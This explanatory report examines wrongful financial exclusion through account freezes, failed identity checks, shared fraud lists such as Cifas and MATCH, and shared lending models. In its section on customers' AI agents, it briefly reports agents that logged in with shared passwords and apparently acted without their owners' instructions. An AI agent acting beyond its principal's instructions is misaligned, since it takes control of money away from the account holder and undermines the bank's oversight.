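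As redress, the bank had to repay the stolen money it had wrongly refused to refund, add a lump sum for the harm caused by the time without access, and pay for an independent administrator to consider claims for larger losses. It could not require anyone to give up the right to sue in return. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* estimated the redress at hundreds of millions of dollars. The CFPB also fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $125 million. U.S. Bank later paid the CFPB a $15 million penalty over its own unemployment cards, and Wells Fargo faced an order that dealt partly with automated account freezes.

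The OCC ended its order against Bank of America in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*), but in August a federal judge sent the claims of more than 100,000 Californians against the bank to trial. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the judge left open whether the bank had acted with "malice or oppression", which could lead to punitive damages (Altshuler Berzon, 2026, *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*).

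The bank defends itself by citing the scale of the crime, which it called "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history" in a filing quoted in American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. It has also argued that reopening every rejected claim would return money to criminals. These arguments would justify delaying some refunds while staff investigated, but they don't explain why the bank sent people to a department that could not answer the phone.

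### Account closures in Europe

Bank of America's filter is unusually well documented because regulators and courts obtained the bank's records. Customers elsewhere rarely learn as much. AlgorithmWatch and the news agency Agence France-Presse spent six months investigating account closures in Europe and reported the results in AlgorithmWatch's podcast *False Positives* (2025).

Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian who ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia, had his accounts blocked without explanation. He moved to another bank, which stopped serving him almost at once. After months of asking, he found that the second bank had mislabelled his money transfers as currency exchange, a business that banks treat as high-risk. The problem took him two years to sort out. Koffi Agodjro, an imam, was serving as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he discovered that his mosque's bank had closed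 its account. The French interior ministry told him that his was not an isolated case.

Banks repeatedly froze or closed the accounts of Muslim groups like Agodjro's, which had to keep opening accounts at different banks to avoid losing access to all their funds at once. The investigation found that small business owners, charities, migrants and political refugees were also affected. Political refugees face a particular danger because data brokers collect accusations against dissidents online, including those made by authoritarian governments, and banks use this material to rate their customers' risk. A model could process such a record correctly and still exclude someone because they had been persecuted.

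Automation's role in the closures is less clear. Andrade's first bank denied using AI to close accounts. After the reporters obtained compliance documents showing that it used automated systems to detect suspicious operations, the bank said that algorithms played a part but a person always had the final say. AlgorithmWatch says it could not reliably confirm whether an algorithm caused either man's closure. It calls such errors "very common" but gives no error rate, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters than people whom a bank flagged correctly. The cases are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to find out why a bank closed an account than of how common such errors are.

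### Mass freezes in Thailand and India

A mule account is one that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. Its owner may be involved in the crime, may have sold access to the account, or may not know about the crime at all. In 2025 Thai authorities tried to recover scam victims' money by tracing it and suspending every account that had received any of it. A food seller's account could therefore be suspended because a scammer had bought lunch with stolen money.

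In mid-September that year, many shop owners and street vendors complained on social media that they could not use their accounts. People queued at cash machines in case their accounts were frozen next, and stallholders put up signs refusing bank transfers. According to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), the central bank later confirmed that fear of freezes had caused unusually high cash withdrawals that month and said that payments were back to normal by October.

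Nobody seems to have settled how many accounts were involved. The Bank of Thailand put suspensions at about 10,000 a week in September and said this was not a significant increase. At that rate, there would have been roughly 100,000 suspensions in the ten or eleven weeks from the start of July, far fewer than the 1 to 3 million in press reports. Either the weekly figure leaves out some kinds of suspension or the larger totals are wrong.

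The number of mistakes is just as uncertain. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reported that officials had reviewed more than 100 cases and unblocked only 11, because most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail. Such a link doesn't show that a freeze was justified, since the lunch stall has one too. In Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025), a central bank official gave a different reason for what appears to be the same figure, saying that only 11 accounts could be released immediately because of "verification limitations". On that reading, many of the other owners had not been cleared yet.

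A separate count has the same problem. More than 1,300 people asked the government's hotline centre to unblock an account, and about 300 supplied the information it needed. The centre unblocked accounts for about 10% of those 300, or roughly 30 people. It never assessed the cases of the other 1,000 or so.

The authorities changed the procedure quickly. Banks had taken three to seven days to release an account, and the new target was four hours, or one working day at most. Staff would review cases three times a day, giving priority to small merchants. Banks would notify customers by text message or app on the night of a suspension and tell them what to do. They would hold only the suspicious sum. The central bank was also building a system to release innocent people's accounts before they asked. These were promises made during a crisis, and the return to normal payments by October suggests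 at most that the promises calmed people down.

Thailand has since planned tougher measures against people it identifies as mules. Under draft criteria described by Thairath, every bank would suspend all of a listed person's accounts and refuse to open new ones. Banks would also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had reported a crime. These early freezes would rely on predicting where stolen money will go instead of tracing it, so the base-rate problem would fully apply again.

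India's freezes also began with tracing. The Mainstream's *Cybercrime crackdown freezes over 36,000 bank accounts, traders left stranded* reported that one fraud case in Faridabad, involving ₹44.3 million, led to freezes on more than 36,000 accounts nationwide. That is about ₹1,200 of stolen money per account. One Mumbai shopkeeper's account was frozen after a customer paid him ₹826.

Indian courts have responded by separating the suspicious money from the rest of the account. One court, which said it was "flooded" with petitions, ruled that police must tell the bank how much to hold and cannot order it to suspend the whole account, LiveLaw reported. The Kerala High Court (2026) has consistently directed banks to let customers keep using their accounts apart from the disputed sum, as long as the bank has no suspicions of its own. The Calcutta High Court went further and ordered the State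 Bank of India to unfreeze a businessman's account because the central bank's guidelines did not authorise a freeze on mere suspicion, according to *'Money Mule' Suspicion Cannot Justify Account Freeze* (Das, 2026).

Days after that report, India's central bank proposed rules that would give banks clearer power to hold money linked to suspected fraud. Banks could hold the amount immediately, and customers would have 20 days to explain the transaction, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts* reported that the hold could last up to 60 days. A home ministry procedure approved in January 2026 already requires banks to release disputed sums under ₹50,000 within 90 days unless a court orders otherwise.

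Holding only the disputed amount doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, but it makes most of them much less harmful. The Mumbai shopkeeper would lose the use of ₹826 and could go on trading. It helps less when the disputed amount is large. *Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi whose bank held more than ₹1.35 million across two accounts without warning. The bank said only that police in Mumbai had asked for the hold after a complaint from a man in Gujarat, and gave the firm the investigating officer's contact details.

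## Failed identity checks

Someone who fails an identity check while applying for an account has no account number to quote when she complains, unlike a customer whose account has been frozen. The bank's staff also can't tell whether she is a thief using someone else's name. Existing customers can end up in the same position. If a customer buys a new phone and her bank asks her to verify herself again, a failed check can lock her out of her account. Staff may then refuse to discuss it with her because they can't tell whether she is its owner.

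Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in a 2019 agency announcement that a false rejection "might be merely an inconvenience" that a second attempt can usually fix. His example was unlocking a phone, whose owner can type a passcode instead. A new applicant has no passcode to fall back on, and if the problem is her passport, a second attempt will probably fail too.

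### The steps of a remote check

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are for US federal agencies and the companies that verify identities for them. They don't bind banks, but they set public limits on the error rates of some verification steps.

1. Software reads the document. It compares the printed details with the barcode or machine-readable lines and looks for signs of tampering. It may reject up to 10% of genuine documents.
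2. It compares faces. It converts the passport photo and the selfie into two lists of numbers, measures how similar they are and accepts the pair if the similarity score reaches a threshold. It may reject up to 1% of genuine pairs.
3. A liveness test checks that the selfie shows a person in front of the camera and not a printed photo, a mask or a screen. Fewer than 7% of such attacks may succeed. NIST gives no corresponding limit on how many live people the test may reject.
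4. The software matches her name, date of birth, address and an official number against government records or commercial databases. It must also check that no record lists her as dead, and NIST recommends checking how long she has had her phone account.

The last step is difficult for people who have recently moved, changed their name or arrived in the country, even when the camera works well.

Small failure rates add up over the four steps. Suppose genuine applicants fail the steps 10%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the time, respectively. The first two figures are NIST's limits, and the others are invented. If the failures are independent, 17% of genuine applicants will fail at least one step.

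NIST also tells providers to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details matched official records, since thieves could use that information to correct stolen data. This also prevents an honest applicant with an outdated address from learning which detail didn't match. Some AI laws exempt identity verification from duties that cover other automated decisions.

### What a stricter threshold costs genuine customers

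A face comparison system makes a false match when it accepts two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two pictures of the same person. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it rejects.

The figures below are invented. They assume 100,000 genuine applicants and 1,000 thieves, each with a stranger's passport.

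| False match rate | Thieves accepted | False non-match rate | Genuine applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 2.5% | 2,500 |

Tightening the false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 stops about one more thief and rejects another 500 genuine applicants. The table understates how much a loose threshold would help real thieves, who can choose passports belonging to people who look like them. Even so, genuine customers bear most of the harm from a stricter threshold.

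In his June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes the threshold as the system owner's way of implementing a policy, and policies differ. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, the EU's border system must achieve a false match rate of 1 in 2,000. NIST requires 1 in 10,000.

A better algorithm improves every row of the table. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* gives false non-match rates of 0.25 to 0.35% for the best algorithms in 2020, at a false match rate of 1 in a million. The companies that verify bank customers may use weaker ones. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that an algorithm from Onfido, an identity-check brand owned by Entrust, placed 178th in NIST's January 2026 ranking for matching visa photos to border photos, more than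 100 places above its predecessor. An algorithm in 178th place could still have a low error rate, and we can't tell from the ranking how many customers it rejects.

### Differences by age, sex and origin

False non-matches and false matches affect different people for different reasons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that collects the agency's test results, explains that false non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera set for people of average height catches very tall or short people at an angle. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, for instance when an algorithm was trained on too few faces from a particular group.

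False match rates can differ enormously between demographic groups. In Grother's most striking example, a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, tested with one threshold for everyone, wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. These are the extremes for one algorithm, and others vary less. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports a test of another system, in which the false match rate was 2.5 times as high for women as for men, 2.6 times the average for people aged 50 and over, and more than eight times as high for Indian faces as for white faces. That study concerned forensic work, so its thresholds may not resemble a bank's.

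The gaps between demographic groups seem to be much smaller for false non-matches, at least with good algorithms. Paravision, a vendor, says on its page *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* that its algorithm's false non-match rate stayed below 0.65% for every demographic group in NIST's June 2023 test, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

When a bank compares a selfie with one passport, a high false match rate for elderly Nigerian women makes it easier for one of them to open an account in another's name. It does not cause the bank to reject the passport's real owner.

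The same error can exclude her if the bank also searches a collection of faces, such as those from earlier fraudulent applications. According to Grother, the chance that an innocent person matches somebody in the collection is roughly the number of faces times the false match rate. With 10,000 faces and a false match rate of 1 in a million, about 1% of honest applicants would match a suspected fraudster. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, the figure would be nearly 10%. With some algorithms, the chance doesn't grow with the size of the collection. NIST requires a person to review any such match before the provider turns the applicant away.

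NIST's guidelines also limit each demographic group's error rate to no more than 25% above the overall rate. The threshold has to be the same for everyone, so a provider with the Innovatrics problem can't make it stricter only for older women. It could raise the threshold for everyone, which would reject more genuine customers in every group, or find a better algorithm.

### Failures outside the laboratory

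NIST tests face recognition on photographs other people have already taken, but a bank applicant has to take her own, perhaps in poor light with a damaged phone, and her passport may be nine years old. Grother lists very poor photographs, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main remaining causes of error. In one test he reports, an algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose earlier photo was taken ten years before, in their early teens. Because that test searched 1.6 million faces, which is harder than comparing two, its percentages don't apply to a bank's check, but old photos make errors more likely there too.

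The best measurement of the whole process comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies technology and other services to US federal agencies. An earlier government plan had reported that face checks for public services falsely rejected people with dark skin more often, according to Biometric Update's *US seeks input for biometrics equity study*. The GSA then recruited 3,991 people to test five commercial products between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and themselves. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed how often each product, identified by a code name, rejected a genuine person at any step.

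| Product | Genuine people rejected | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None beyond the margin of error |
| Badger | 14.3% | None beyond the margin of error |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer rejections of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More rejections of Black participants and those with the darkest skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | High rejection rates overall |

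Even the best product rejected one genuine person in ten. In the study, a product counted as equitable if every group's rejection rate fell within a margin around the average. The margins were so wide that Badger could have rejected 22% of one group and still passed, so "equitable" means only that the study could not detect a difference.

The 10.5% may overstate the share of people a bank would finally turn away. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they could not correct a blurred photo and try again. A second attempt would cut the rate to about 1% if every failure were a random accident, but would not change it if every failure came from a worn licence. Fatima and colleagues also left out people who abandoned the study, some of whom may have struggled with the technology, and did not report how many frauds each product caught. GSA planned to analyse which step caused the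 most rejections and whether newer phones helped. That analysis would show how much of the problem better face recognition could fix.

Of the evidence here, this study applies best to commerce. A privacy assessment for the project listed TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet as suppliers, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). The published results use code names and don't match them to these companies. A bank could buy similar products but set its own thresholds, allow more attempts or have staff review failed checks, so its rejection rate might be quite different.

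Better face recognition would not prevent failures caused by a name change. Suppose the upholsterer has married since she got her passport. Her photo matches, but her passport and address record show different surnames. NIST recommends, but does not require, that providers offer a "trusted referee", a trained person who can look at further evidence such as a marriage certificate.

### Biometric checks for food rations in India

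A failed identity check does the most harm when people depend on what the check gives access to. In the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand, the government began requiring people to prove their identity biometrically, usually with a fingerprint, before they could collect subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies the change using a randomised experiment, in which some areas adopted the requirement before others, and a natural experiment based on the government's later reforms. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

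According to the study's 2020 working paper, the experiment found that the biometric requirement alone did not reduce leakage (food that never reached the intended people), but it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not already registered an ID. Leakage fell later, when the government began using the transaction records to decide how much food to send. Jean Drèze and his co-authors object, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Ideas for India), that public summaries of the study gave the false impression that the experiment had shown a fall in leakage. Their objection weakens the case for biometric checks but does not affect the finding that people lost benefits.

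The 1.5 to 2 million figure counts people who lost access at any point in the reforms, so a bank should not treat it as an error rate for biometrics. The settings also differ, because ration recipients had to pass a fingerprint check each time they collected food and had no substitute for the programme, while the upholsterer takes a selfie once and can try another bank. The 10% loss among people without a registered ID is more relevant to commerce, because it suggests that a check can exclude people for missing paperwork even if the matching technology works perfectly.

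Researchers could count the losses in Jharkhand because the government had a list of people entitled to food. A bank has no such list of genuine applicants, so its wrongful rejections are as hard to count as a lender's.

### How deepfakes raise the bar

A stricter face comparison would do little to stop deepfakes. A deepfake made from the upholsterer's own photos resembles her passport photo because it shows her face, and NIST's guidelines say that face comparison does not prevent these attacks. The bank has to tighten the liveness test and the checks for forged or injected video instead.

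Staff can mistake poor equipment for fraud during video identity checks. NIST tells them to look for delays, sound and picture out of sync, and inconsistent skin tone or resolution. A slow connection and a cheap camera can cause all of these.

A genuine selfie also looks more suspicious when deepfakes are more common. Suppose the upholsterer's selfie has an odd blur around her hair, which is ten times as common in fakes as in genuine selfies, and the bank rejects any selfie with more than a 10% chance of being fake. If 1 application in 1,000 is a deepfake, the blur raises the chance that her selfie is fake to 1%, and she passes. If 1 in 50 is a deepfake, the blur raises it to 17%, and she fails.

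Banks have a good reason to reject more people as deepfakes spread, but it is unclear how far they have done so. NIST tightened its required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes this to better technology and alignment with other standards. A provider with good enough technology can meet the tighter limit without rejecting more genuine people.

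### When a customer's AI agent logs in

Passing the first identity check does not establish who uses the account later. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for Axios based mostly on unnamed sources, that major US banks were detecting customers' AI agents inside accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their passwords and permission to log in. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions.

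Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Most banks had allowed, or were moving towards allowing, read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money.

Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an AI agent did, and one executive told Mills that banks struggle to tell an authorised agent from one that has broken in. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* notes that customers who hand over a password usually also break the bank's terms, which require them to keep control of their own login.

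Blocking an agent is different from excluding its owner. If the upholsterer uses an agent to pay her suppliers and the bank blocks it, she can log in and pay them herself. She loses some time, and the bank has a fair reason for the rule. If the bank mistakes the agent for a thief and freezes her account, that is an ordinary false alarm. Her breach of the terms may justify a warning or a new password, but it hardly justifies keeping her from her money once she has shown that she authorised the agent.

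The harder case is a customer who can't manage the bank's app alone, perhaps because she is blind or has a severe tremor. For her, the agent may be the only practical way to pay a bill without help. Read-only access would let her hear her balance but not pay the bill. Banks already let people act for a customer under a power of attorney, so they accept in principle that someone else may operate an account. A bank could give an agent its own login, with a spending limit and a record of its actions, or offer her another way to pay on her own. If it blocks the agent and offers neither, it has wrongly excluded her, even though her account is still open.

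## Being refused everywhere: shared lists and shared models

When one bank turns the upholsterer down, she loses time and perhaps gets a worse price, but she can try another bank, which helps if it judges her independently. In market-wide exclusion, every firm she could reasonably turn to refuses her for the same underlying reason, so she can't get the service at all.

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, it is one in ten. An auditor who checked the lenders one at a time would find the same error rate in both cases. Good applicants would also average one wrongful refusal each in both cases, but with a shared model, all the refusals would fall on the same tenth of applicants.

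Real markets fall somewhere in between. Suppose the ten lenders share nothing, but a tenth of good applicants have thin credit files. Each lender wrongly refuses 55% of those applicants and 5% of other good applicants, which still averages 10%. About 1 good applicant in 4,000 will then be refused by all ten lenders, and almost all of these people will have thin files. Actual credit markets are therefore unlikely to reach a rate as low as one in ten billion.

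Firms add to this overlap when they share a record about a person, and when they share a vendor, data or a base model.

### How a name gets onto Britain's largest fraud list

Cifas, a not-for-profit body with nearly 800 members in banking, retail, insurance and telecoms, runs the UK's National Fraud Database. Members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). Identity fraud made up 54% of the cases, and the database also lists victims so that firms can protect them, so the total is not a count of suspects. Honest customers have more reason to worry about "misuse of facility" markers, which allege that the real account holder misused her own account, for instance by passing on stolen money. Members filed more than 106,000 of these in 2025, up 43%. Money-mule cases rose by 69% in the first half of 2026, and 17% involved people under 21, according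 to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026).

A firm has to contribute its own cases in order to search everyone else's. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set four conditions for an entry:

1. The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime.
2. The evidence is "clear, relevant and rigorous".
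3. The conduct fits one of the database's case types.
4. The member has refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud, with a few exceptions.

A member must file any case that meets the standard, so a bank that closes an account for fraud can't always keep the matter between itself and the customer. The standard once mentioned reporting to the police but no longer does, as an ombudsman noted in *DRN 5681712*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

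The Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions seem to differ on how much proof a bank needs to justify a marker. In *DRN 6276539*, about a Barclays mortgage application, reasonable grounds for suspicion were enough. In *DRN 5896056*, about a Santander customer who had received fraudulent payments, the bank needed "strong evidence" that he was deliberately dishonest, and it had to give him a chance to explain. The two decisions are consistent if the bank doesn't have to be certain but does need evidence about what the customer knew, not only about what passed through the account. Missing information doesn't meet that test. In *DRN 3149089*, Santander could not verify a man's income, and the ombudsman held that this called for further enquiries but did not by itself justify a marker.

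Most fraud markers last up to six years, while a marker showing that someone was a victim of impersonation lasts 13 months, according to Mondaq's *CIFAS markers explained*.

### What other firms do with a marker

Members can search the database before they supply a product or hire someone. Cifas' *Information for Consumers* states that a member "must not simply reject an application" when it finds a match, but has to investigate further. But Jeremy Asher, a solicitor who specialises in overturning markers, told McKeon (2023), in *Innocent people losing bank accounts thanks to AI, lawyer warns*, that many firms process applications automatically and "just won't look behind it". Cifas replied that a marker is a trigger for investigation and that strict rules govern its use in automated systems.

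Neither side gave figures, and Asher mostly meets people for whom the system has failed. But a lender considering a £3,000 loan has little financial reason to pay for an investigation when it could refuse the loan instead.

Markers have had less effect on existing accounts. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, reported in *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025) that only one firm was rechecking its customers against the database in real time, so most others missed markers added later. This passage is quoted on Cifas' product page for *Vision*. The regulator saw the missed markers as a weakness in the fight against money mules, but they helped people who were wrongly listed, whose existing accounts might survive as long as they didn't apply for new ones. Vision sends members real-time alerts, so they would miss fewer of these later markers.

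One firm's suspicion can also lead another firm to file a marker. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5946650*, Santander said that details in a man's loan application matched those used in fraudulent applications elsewhere, and that it was therefore obliged to file a marker itself. The new entry is useful if the earlier firms were right, but if they were wrong, the next firm may find several entries and treat them as independent findings, just as an investigator might count two alerts from the same cash deposits as separate evidence.

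### The Which? investigation

*Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer group Which?, found that a Cifas marker can leave someone unable to get a bank account, a mortgage or even a phone contract. The firm that files the marker doesn't have to tell the person. An investigator took the same view of NatWest's duties in the case behind the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4158369*. The marker doesn't appear on credit reports, so people have to ask Cifas for their data to find it. Many first suspect something when other firms refuse them. Their repeated applications can lower their credit scores, so an error on the fraud list can also damage a separate record that lenders consult.

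A lawyer who handles such cases told Lipson that some of his clients had naively given their bank details to a friend. Others were small businesses whose customers falsely accused them of fraud to get a refund and keep the goods. He had also often seen banks misread the finances of Nigerian clients, whose legitimate business funds sometimes pass through networks of acquaintances because sterling is hard to obtain.

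According to Lipson's figures for 2022–23, Cifas members added 70,000 misuse markers in a year, and the ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas and upheld 31% of them. Cifas responded that its members had prevented £1.6 billion of fraud in 2022, and that the ombudsman overturned very few cases compared with the 409,000 filed that year.

These figures support Cifas up to a point, since 31% of 1,155 is about 360, or less than 0.1% of 409,000. But people can't complain about a marker they don't know about, and the 409,000 presumably includes many impersonation cases in which nobody accused the person named. Neither number gives the true error rate. If 1% of the 70,000 misuse markers were wrong, 700 people would be affected in one year.

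### American lists

American banks use account-screening agencies such as ChexSystems and Early Warning Services. Banks report customers who left an overdraft unpaid or whom they suspect of fraud, and other banks check the reports before opening an account. ChexSystems generally keeps an entry for five years. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers these agencies, so a bank that refuses an applicant because of a report must tell them which agency supplied it.

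Businesses that take cards can also be put on a separate list, Mastercard's MATCH. When a payment company drops a merchant for certain reasons, including fraud and excessive chargebacks (payments reversed after a customer's dispute), it must add the merchant to the list, usually for five years. A merchant can be listed for excessive chargebacks without any finding that it was dishonest. If a run of disputes put the upholsterer on MATCH, she could keep her bank account and still struggle to find a company to process her customers' cards.

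### How much proof a listing should need

A New Zealand case from 2026 shows how little evidence a bank may have when it lists someone. In February a man called Howard received $300 in his account, and somebody spent it before another bank reported that it came from a scam. Howard had let his son use a card on the account. He said his son had told him to expect money from a buyer, and that he had questioned his son and blocked the card after a second payment.

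When the bank asked Howard about the $300, he replied the same day and promised screenshots of his son's messages. The next day the bank told him it was closing his accounts, and it reported him to a shared fraud data exchange as a complicit money mule. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank lacked sufficient evidence to report customer as complicit in scam* (2026) held that the bank was entitled to close the accounts but should first have given him a fair chance to produce his evidence. It also held that the bank should not have reported him as complicit, because it had no firm evidence that he knew about the fraud. On the ombudsman's recommendation, the bank amended the report, apologised and paid him $500.

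The bank knew that scam money had arrived, that someone had spent it and that Howard had shared his card. All of this would also be true of an innocent father whose son had lied to him. These facts justified suspecting the account but were almost no evidence of Howard's intentions.

The ombudsman was right to demand more for the report than for the closure, because a closure ends one relationship while a listing affects decisions at firms that have never dealt with the person. Suppose that listing a real mule saves other firms £2,000, and that listing an innocent person costs him £8,000 over the life of the entry. By the break-even rule that banks can apply to payments, a listing does more good than harm only if the chance of guilt exceeds 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), or 80%. The bank that files the report neither gains the £2,000 nor loses the £8,000, so it has little financial reason to find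 out whether the chance is 80% or 30%. The list's rules have to make the bank find out, at least by requiring evidence that the person acted knowingly and a real opportunity for him to reply.

A high standard lets some mules through. Professional Security's *FCA on money mules* reports that the FCA's reviewers found firms that had closed mules' accounts without filing them. Some firms had policies of not filing certain age groups or small losses. The regulator invited the industry to suggest improvements if firms were holding back to protect unwitting mules. An entry could record only what the bank can show, such as "received scam money, knowledge not established". That would warn other banks without accusing the customer, but it would help the customer only if those banks' systems treated it differently from an accusation.

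### Is a shared model a wrong in itself?

Firms can also exclude the same person without communicating about her. Several lenders may buy the same vendor's score, or build separate models that all use a debt listed by mistake in her credit file. They may also adapt the same base model, a general-purpose model that a developer has already trained.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such uniformity raises a moral problem that a single bad decision does not.

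1. A decision is arbitrary when the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own goals badly. A lender's model might penalise people who attended a certain college because the few in its training data happened to default.
2. One lender's arbitrary refusal does not, as such, wrong the applicant. A lender may owe her honesty and freedom from racial discrimination, but it doesn't owe her an efficient pursuit of its own profits.
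3. If many lenders use the same model, or models trained on the same data, they will refuse the same people.
4. Exclusion from most of an important area of life, such as credit or work, does serious harm and needs a justification.
5. An arbitrary rule has no justification. A rule that predicts well has some, but a lender's profit may not be enough to justify so much harm.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Creel and Hellman don't defend at length. They point out that theories of justice based on capabilities, autonomy or the position of the worst off could all support it. The second premise is easier to dispute. A person who needs a loan to keep working might reasonably think that a lender owes her some care even if nine others would lend to her.

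If the harm comes from uniform decisions, the remedy is to make decisions vary, even where nobody can identify the errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. Creel and Hellman would have a firm choose at random among such models for each decision, so that an applicant whom one model misjudges still has a chance. This wouldn't work for a fraud list, whose purpose is to make firms respond to the same information, so the protection there has to come from the standard of proof for listing someone.

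A shared model may be more accurate than lenders' own models and still leave more good applicants with no lender. Suppose ten lenders' own models each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants, while a shared model wrongly refuses only 10%. The shared model halves the number of wrongful refusals, but every lender now refuses the same 10% of good applicants. If the ten separate models made independent errors, all ten lenders would refuse only about one good applicant in ten million. Independence is unrealistic, so a fairer comparison is the earlier market with thin files, where all ten lenders refused 1 good applicant in 4,000. The shared model would need an error rate of 0.025% to match that.

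Independent mistakes have a disadvantage too, because they give applicants who will default more chances of being approved. If each of ten lenders wrongly approves 10% of these applicants, 65% of them will find at least one willing lender, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model. Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* similarly justifies data sharing on the ground that fraudsters move between industries looking for a weak point.

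### When a more accurate model makes decisions worse

The accuracy objection depends on better individual decisions adding up to better decisions overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that they don't always do so. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a shared ranking that is more accurate. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

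A small example shows how. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. With errors that follow a standard statistical model of noisy rankings (the Mallows model), the average value of a firm's hire is:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
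| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by switching to the shared ranking whatever its rival does, but once both have switched, each gets 61.8 instead of 62.1. The firm that chooses second can no longer use a separate ranking, which might have identified a strong candidate the first firm missed. It repeats the first firm's mistake instead, and the chance that nobody hires the best candidate rises from 11.6% to 12.7%.

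The loss here is tiny, and the theorem shows only that such losses are possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Lending differs from both models because a lender can approve everyone who passes instead of having to settle for a second choice. Overall welfare is also a total, so it can stay high while the same few people get nothing.

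### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

The first large measurements came from older commercial systems. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used records from 2020 to 2022 of how products from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft handled eleven datasets of text, images and speech. On one dataset of spoken digits, three products failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on the same recording in under 3% of cases, but this happened in 13%.

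When one product improved, only 10% of its gains were on items that both rivals had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Some items may have been harder than others, and Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty. They did report that people had no trouble labelling the examples of shared failure they looked at.

Language models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them. This suggests that lenders who each choose the best available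 model may make similar errors.

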